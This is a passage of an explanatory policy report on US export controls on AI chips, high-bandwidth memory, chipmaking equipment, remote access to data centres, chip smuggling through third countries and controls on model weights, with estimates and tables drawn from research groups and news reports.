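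Chinese factories used the delays to stock up on machines, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024. The allies also did not copy the American control on people, so Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep servicing machines already sold. In October 2023 BIS relaxed that control for Americans working for companies based in closely allied countries.

Controlling factories by what they make left another gap. A new factory may claim to produce older chips, buy equipment on that basis and later switch to making advanced chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that Huawei was building its own factories and that not all of them were under export controls.

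### The December 2024 package

Until late 2024, BIS limited the processors China could buy but not the memory that Chinese companies attached to their own processors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies joined by thousands of vertical connections. It sits beside the processor and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of it.

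On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that from December 31 exporters would need licenses for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimeter, a threshold that every type then in production exceeded. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover memory made in South Korea. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) argued that advanced AI models and supercomputers needed such memory. The control did not apply to HBM already mounted on a finished processor, so Nvidia could keep shipping H20s.

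It also came late. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List. Many were Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier, which has close ties to Huawei. BIS wrote that China wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry to support its military. For 16 of the listed organizations, a foreign company needed a license to supply advanced equipment if the machine contained even one chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls, so the rule mainly affected suppliers in places such as South Korea, Singapore and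 Malaysia.

BIS made a mistake in its controls on DRAM, the memory that is stacked to make HBM. It replaced the 18-nanometer threshold with two criteria based on an industry forecast, covering DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Real 18-nanometer chips were less dense than the forecast, so the controls no longer covered some factories that BIS had meant to include. Six weeks later, BIS changed the figures to 0.0026 and 0.20 and added any DRAM die with more than 3,000 vertical connections. BIS did not add CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker and its best hope of producing HBM domestically, to the Entity List in December.

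### Checks on factory customers

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC had already alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but Epoch AI describes it as a shell that Huawei used to buy about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers.

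The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that Huawei accumulated more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so the stock could have supplied up to 1.45 million chips, about as many AI chips as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The foreign direct product rule clearly covered these orders, but it failed to stop them because TSMC did not know, or did not find out, whom it was supplying.

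The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on January 15, 2025, with a rule for chip factories, which it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025). It also blacklisted 16 companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo.

Under earlier guidance, factories were to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained that this was not enough, because some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the performance limits. A customer could also take bare dies from the factory and have another company package them into a more powerful product, and contracts could forbid the factory from examining the design.

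Factories must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below is a restricted data-center chip. They can overcome that presumption if the chip's designer qualifies as trusted. BIS approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries also qualified if the factory reported on them every quarter, but from April 13, 2026, these designers had to apply for approval too.

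For anyone else, either a factory outside China that packages the chip itself or one of 24 approved packaging companies must confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The factory can estimate a die's transistor count without trusting its customer, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimeter, which is about 90 million for TSMC's 7-nanometer process. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimeters, so each would count as roughly 60 billion transistors, twice the new limit. The old warning might not have applied to them, because a bare die has no HBM attached. The new rule should catch a repeat of the Sophgo orders if the approved companies are honest.

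### The 7-nanometer phone chip

In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC had made in a Chinese factory. The processor was much more advanced than the 14-nanometer threshold BIS had set.

The phone showed that the controls had not stopped Chinese technology from advancing, but making it did not require a technical breakthrough. SMIC used multipatterning on DUV machines it had bought before the Dutch controls took effect. TSMC had used the same method for its first 7-nanometer chips in 2018. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so the method is slow and spoils more chips. That October, CSIS wrote that the controls would be less effective if China could make such chips efficiently and in large numbers, which nobody had yet shown.

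SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and expected that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that SMIC got far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC did. It also cited a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needed about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

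Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips have larger dies. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimeters work. At the same defect rate, only about 18 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies. This is probably why Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters for the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC.

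### China's AI chip output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based the estimate on the memory available for each chip model.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
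| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM, and half use none. Epoch AI based its smuggling estimate on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high, since Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

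Huawei's chips are also weak. The 950DT, its best, performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's would equal that of 23 million. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, each roughly seven times as powerful on average. These figures compare advertised speeds, and Nvidia's more mature software probably makes the real difference larger.

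Cambricon, another Chinese supplier, aimed to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for scarce HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips, which would put the national total at the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s, or about 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

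Chinese customers want more AI chips than the country's chipmakers can deliver. In *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, Liang (2026) reported in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) summarized a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT. At the reported price, the B300's advantage would be more than sixfold.

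The December 2024 controls only partly explain the memory shortage. HBM is scarce everywhere, and even Nvidia has considered putting less of it on its next flagship chip. But Nvidia can bid for the world's supply, while Huawei has to rely on smugglers, a shrinking stockpile and inexperienced Chinese producers. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

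The restrictions on machines matter more in the long run. Epoch AI expects China's HBM production to grow so quickly that by 2028 the low performance of each chip will limit Huawei almost as much as the memory shortage. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC has little room to improve without EUV machines, which China is unlikely to build before 2030.

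Huawei plans to get around this by stacking one layer of logic on another, starting with phone chips in 2026 and extending to AI chips in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. The United States restricts Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical connections, but Tokyo Electron can still sell its own. Nvidia, however, expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, using a much denser process.

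## Third countries: rented computing, chip quotas and smuggling

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced American chip may still be able to use one. It can rent time on the chip in a foreign data center, buy it through a subsidiary abroad or pay someone to smuggle it into China. The October 2022 rule did little about the first two. The Biden administration later addressed all three, and by January 2025 it was planning to ration chips to most countries.

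### How each route works

Renting chips over the internet, known as remote access, gives a customer most of the benefits of owning them. An engineer in Shanghai can upload a program and training data to a data center in Malaysia, let the chips there run for two months and download the trained model's weights. The main difference is that the data center can cut the customer off, while a chip already in China keeps working even if US rules change.

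The 2022 rule depended mostly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could buy chips that the head office in Beijing could not, and then let the head office use them remotely. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) quotes BIS as finding that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries "in a range of uncontrolled destinations".

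*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, describes two main smuggling methods. In the simpler one, a shell company buys a modest number of chips from a reseller in a third country and sends them on to China. In the more ambitious one, smugglers set up a real cloud company, which buys in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker and passes on part of each order. An inspector who visits such a company will find a working data center. Other tricks are often basic, such as labeling servers as tea or toys.

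The profits from smuggling are large. In one reported deal, about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips once they are in China, so dealers can advertise them openly.

Renting appears to give China more computing power than smuggling does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the computing power available to China matched the speed of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese companies' own chips and chips rented abroad supplied most of it. Smuggled chips and legal imports supplied smaller but still significant shares.

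### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether American export controls applied to a new kind of business, in which customers ran their programs on a provider's computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the controls did not apply, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

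BIS made some exceptions. Sending controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer was an export. American providers also needed a license if they knew that their service would directly help to build missiles in certain countries, including China, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS counted awareness of a high probability of this as knowledge. But the company's letter had explained that a provider cannot see what its customers are running, so one that didn't ask would rarely know enough to need a license.

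The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) considered a related question about cloud applications that people use without downloading them, and stood by its earlier position, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When the country-wide chip controls began in 2022, a Chinese company could therefore rent the chips it was no longer allowed to buy, even from an American provider.

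The 2009 opinion made sense for a law about goods crossing borders, and it let American cloud companies sell ordinary services such as email and data storage without screening every customer. It fits AI badly because developers want the chips in order to train a model, and they can download the trained model from anywhere.

### Biden's first responses

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operated. It also extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries that it considered risky, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

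This left out several countries with fast-growing data center industries. If it had no Chinese parent, a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could still buy any number of advanced chips without a license and rent them to Chinese customers.

In 2009 BIS told cloud providers that they did not have to ask who was renting from them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

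The proposal would have gathered information but not stopped anyone from renting. It also did not cover foreign cloud companies unless they resold an American company's service, so a Chinese customer could have avoided the questions by renting from one that did not. The administration left office without finishing the rule.

The third measure gave trusted data center operators easier access to chips. Data centers in the countries with license requirements had to apply for a license for each large shipment of chips, which could take months. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Data Center Validated End User program, which let a trusted operator receive chips and other controlled equipment without a separate license for each order. The authorization covered almost everything on the Commerce Control List that a data center needs, except certain military items.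 In return, operators had to open their security and customer records to American officials. The program gave BIS some influence over how foreign data centers treated their Chinese customers, but only if the data centers wanted the status.

### Quotas for most of the world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced this patchwork with a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with some exemptions. It also covered the weights of some AI models. The White House presented the rule as a way to spread American AI while stopping smuggling and closing other gaps.

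The limits on a buyer depended on where it was located and headquartered. Eighteen partners faced almost none: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred, and all other countries were subject to quotas.

| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips |
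|---|---|
| Company based in one of the 18 partners, buying for use there | None |
| Small buyer in a quota country | About 1,700 a year without a license |
| All licensed buyers in a quota country together | About 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
| Trusted company from the United States or a partner | 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one quota country |
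| Trusted company from a quota country | About 320,000 over two years |
| Company based in China | Presumption of denial |

The trusted companies in the fourth row, such as a large American cloud provider, also could not put more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners. American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100s could place up to 70,000 in India and would need at least four quota countries to use its full 25 percent. The White House said one aim was "keeping frontier training at home", so the quotas protected the American lead from friendly countries as well as from China.

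The quotas were in units of TPP, the speed measure BIS had used for individual chips since 2023. Gibson Dunn gives the country quota as 790 million TPP. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the quota in H100s was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

A small buyer's yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP equaled 1,700 H100s. Faster chips used up the quota sooner. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country that bought only B200s would have reached its limit at about 22,000 chips.

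Suppose a Polish cloud company had ordered 5,000 H100s in 2026. Their combined TPP is about 79 million, almost three times the yearly allowance, so the seller would have needed to apply for a license and include a purchase order or contract showing the actual volume. BIS would have presumed in favor of approval and deducted the 79 million from Poland's three-year quota, using up a tenth of it. Once other Polish buyers had taken the rest, BIS would have presumed against any further license.

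The company could have avoided the national quota by becoming a trusted operator, if it met BIS's rules on ownership, physical security, staff, suppliers and customers. It could also have rented computing power from an American cloud provider with a Polish data center. Building its own data center in Germany would not have helped, because its headquarters would still have been in Poland. If the company had belonged to a Chinese parent, BIS would have presumed from the start that it should refuse the sale.

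The rule also restricted the renting of computing power. According to Gibson Dunn, companies could use the exemptions only if they did not sell AI computing services to customers from China or the other embargoed countries. BIS could limit remote access without declaring it an export, because it controlled the chips and could require buyers to promise not to rent to such customers.

The allowance for small buyers was a weak point. Orders within it needed no license and did not count against the national quota. BIS would have added together one company's orders from different sellers. But smugglers already usually bought through shell companies, and BIS could not easily have known that ten small companies belonged to the same smuggler. Together, those ten could have bought 17,000 H100s a year.

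### The case against the quotas

Nvidia attacked the rule the day it appeared. It complained that the administration had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret, and warned that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and restrict technology found in ordinary gaming computers without making the United States safer. Nvidia had an obvious interest, since the quotas limited its sales in most countries, but it was right that officials had never before rationed a commercial product to so much of the world over a concern about one country.

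Countries under quotas objected to being treated as security risks. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, which was particularly awkward for the EU because companies are supposed to be able to invest anywhere in its single market on equal terms. Two European commissioners responded that the bloc was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk, and Polish officials protested too. Israel, Singapore and several NATO allies were also under quotas.

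Gibson Dunn thought these countries were all left out because American officials did not think their governments had adopted strong enough controls on AI chips and computing power. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement to align its rules with those of the United States. The White House argued that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to need no license, and that the rule would speed them up.

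Critics also warned that countries short of American chips would turn to Chinese ones. This objection was weak in 2025, when Huawei could not meet demand in China, but it could have become more serious later. A country whose quota Washington could cut at will might reasonably look for a second supplier when planning its data centers for the next decade.

The quotas never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. That week, President Trump was in the Gulf promoting large data centers with American chips in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which would both have faced quotas.

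BIS promised a replacement but took eighteen months to formally withdraw the old rule. Morrison Foerster notes that during this time companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, since some parts had only restated earlier BIS guidance. Meanwhile, Malaysia and Singapore could keep importing chips without licenses.

### How many chips reached China illegally

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. Researchers start with the cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered and try to estimate how many others there are.

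CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated both smuggling methods thousands of times, varying factors such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

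CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Dealers have reason to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same goods, so it called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips that had allegedly gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to include undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one probably sold in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000.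 Combining the two estimates gave 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

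These estimates share methods and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI modeled its count of dealers on the CNAS method, and all three relied on many of the same news reports. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumed that it was between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same known cases, a 10 percent share implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent share.

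Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list. One involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Neither case had been proven when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to hide what leaves Malaysia, but Chinese importers have much less reason to lie about what arrives. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, though rarely by a factor of six. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents.

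Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about three times that of all the H20s China legally imported before the April 2025 ban, and three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. It would be about a third of the computing power inside China, but only 3 percent of the world's. Smuggling grew in 2025, partly because the H20 ban gave buyers another reason to seek illegal chips. Some have appeared in Chinese military purchasing records, but commercial companies probably bought most smuggled chips, since they buy far more chips than the military does.

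### Prosecutions and staff

In the biggest prosecution, the Justice Department accused several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not store or use so many servers. Prosecutors alleged that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s.

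Most other cases are much smaller. The company Hao Global apparently got about 1,800 H100s into China, according to a plea deal. Prosecutors in Florida charged people connected with Janford Realtor, a supposed real estate company, in a case involving 400 A100s. Singapore's authorities arrested three men and charged them with fraud in a case involving $390 million worth of servers.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also announced that fines had increased eighteenfold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, and a few large settlements can change it greatly.

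BIS has few people for this work. CNAS put the bureau's enforcement budget at about $55 million a year and found that it had fallen in real terms, even as the bureau took on new controls on Russia and on AI chips. At $250,000 per employee, including offices and travel, that would pay for about 220 people to enforce all of BIS's controls worldwide. Three reported smuggling deals alone likely made about $140 million in profit. The White House asked Congress to increase BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026.

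CNAS thought better information would help more than extra inspectors alone. It proposed that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changed hands, that whistleblowers receive a share of the fines, and that chips include software to prove they are not in China. The software would let BIS check thousands of chips without visiting them and identify which exporter had sold any chip that failed the check.

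### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly the export control system can react even when it detects a problem. Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and soon became one of Nvidia's larger customers in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none had.

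The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation, which is still open.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Bloomberg's finding that the company kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off. Megaspeed had also bought from a server maker, Aivres, which was not bound by Nvidia's refusal. The US government could have required every supplier to get a license to sell to Megaspeed by putting it on the Entity List, but did not do so until November 23, 2026, seventeen months after the inspection.

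The delay caused a quarrel inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). A majority of the Entity List committee can add a company, but Commerce writes and publishes the listing and can apparently delay it. The listing also covered six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which should make it harder for Megaspeed to keep buying under another name.

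The US government relies partly on chip sellers such as Nvidia to check their own customers, and some restricted chips still reached China through intermediaries in third countries. Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A year later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips to most countries but exempted 18 allies and partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

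Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that she committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly playing down her role at the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

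The Diffusion Rule might have reduced the number of chips that went missing. The missing chips, most of them newer than the H100, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. That is more than twice what the rule would have let all of Malaysia's licensed buyers combined import through 2027. Some of the chips arrived before the quotas would have begun, and Megaspeed might have tried to qualify as a trusted company. But BIS would have had to approve its large orders in advance.

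### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Trump administration released its long-promised replacement, an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) that took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is very unusual for BIS.

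The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. If a data center starts serving Chinese customers after the original sale, the requirement can apply to later transfers of the chips, even for an owner who had no part in that sale. BIS counts linked data centers as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

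The limit is about 760 H100s, enough for DeepSeek to have trained its V3 model in about five months. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. It could not easily combine those chips to train one large model, but it could use them to run finished models.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. These systems use many chips, and a data centre operator may struggle to tell whether a tenant is ranking videos or training a language model. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 similarly could not see what its customers were running.

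The second part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. It also restores the earlier license requirements for the countries BIS added in 2023. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if the supplier reports the shipments. There are no national quotas. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further license requirements, and BIS could put organizations on the Entity List.

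This revives much of what Biden's officials had wanted, with less trouble for allies. Poland can again buy as many chips as it likes, while a company like Megaspeed would need a license even for its first order. It also puts a heavy burden on BIS's small staff, who must now review applications from some of the world's fastest-growing data center markets.

The controls on renting depend on what suppliers know about a data center's tenants. A Chinese company could rent through a foreign front company, just as smugglers buy chips through one. The 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies verify their customers never became law. A supplier that ignores strong signs that a tenant has a Chinese parent company would still break the rule, but BIS would have to find out and prove it.

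Some opponents of chip sales want to keep renting legal. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in an article for CNAS that America should rent chips to China instead of selling them. An American provider can suspend a customer and keep the hardware, and a Chinese military laboratory may hesitate to send secret calculations to a foreign computer. But commercial developers don't have that worry, and the PLA can use any models they publish.

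Operators have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule. Those already serving Chinese customers above the limit must get a license by about February 17 or face restrictions on future chip supplies. Morrison Foerster also warned that BIS had made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. If BIS acts on those assertions, data centers that relied on its 2009 advice may challenge it in court.

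## Controls on AI models themselves

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can run it on a few servers, without the thousands of chips used to train it. Until 2025, US export controls covered the chips and the machines that make them, but not the models. Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (May 2024) reported that the Commerce Department was considering limits on exports of closed-weight models. At the time, nothing stopped OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic from selling such a model to almost anyone in the world.

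Officials and outside researchers feared that an adversary would use the models for cyberattacks or to create biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security expected attackers to use AI for larger, faster and more evasive cyberattacks. Researchers at RAND and Gryphon Scientific had noted that advanced models could provide information useful for making biological weapons. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that models were an obvious potential choke point, but that it "remains to be seen" whether Washington could control their export in practice.

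### The options in 2024

The simplest option was a limit based on the amount of computation used in training. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI already required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers decide how much computation to use before training, so they would know in advance whether a limit applied.

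But computation is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and a worse one to its dangers. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security called the threshold "a good temporary measure" until better ways of measuring risk became available. Reuters reported that officials might choose a lower threshold and combine it with other factors, such as the training data or a model's ability to design proteins for a weapon.

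A test of dangerous abilities would have addressed the fears more directly. However, nobody can test a model until the developer has trained it, so a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing whether it could export the model. Passing the test would also not prove that a model was safe, because a model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed when someone words the request differently or gives it better tools.

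In May 2024, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have explicitly let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems and stop Americans from helping foreigners develop dangerous ones. The bill would also have made open-weight models easier to restrict. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month, but it never became law.

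Open-weight models were the hardest to regulate. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export policy at the Commerce Department, had said in December 2023 that his agency was looking at ways to control them. But export regulations do not apply to technology that is already published, and a federal court had ruled in a 1996 encryption case that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution. The plan that leaked in May 2024 excluded open-weight models.

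There was also a case for doing nothing. American companies already had strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, and Fist thought China was only about two years behind in developing its own models.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The Biden administration used a computation threshold in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule created a new export control code, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporting them to any country required a license, with exceptions for trusted partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security said a lower threshold would not work because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

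The rule counted operations with the usual rule of thumb of six per weight for each word fragment. Two of the six run the model forward, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. For a whole training run, this gives:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the weights and tokens are the word fragments. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments:

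6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is 38 percent of the threshold. With the same number of weights, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion fragments to reach it.

| Model | Weights used per fragment | Training fragments | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
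| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Hypothetical closed model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |

Even at full speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, BIS did not believe any existing model had reached the threshold, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is one reason it was so cheap to train.

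The threshold was poorly suited to addressing the fear of biological weapons, because specialized biology models take far less computation to train than large chatbots. Training ESM3, one of the largest protein models of 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold. The executive order set a lower threshold for such models, but the export rule did not.

### The link to the best open model

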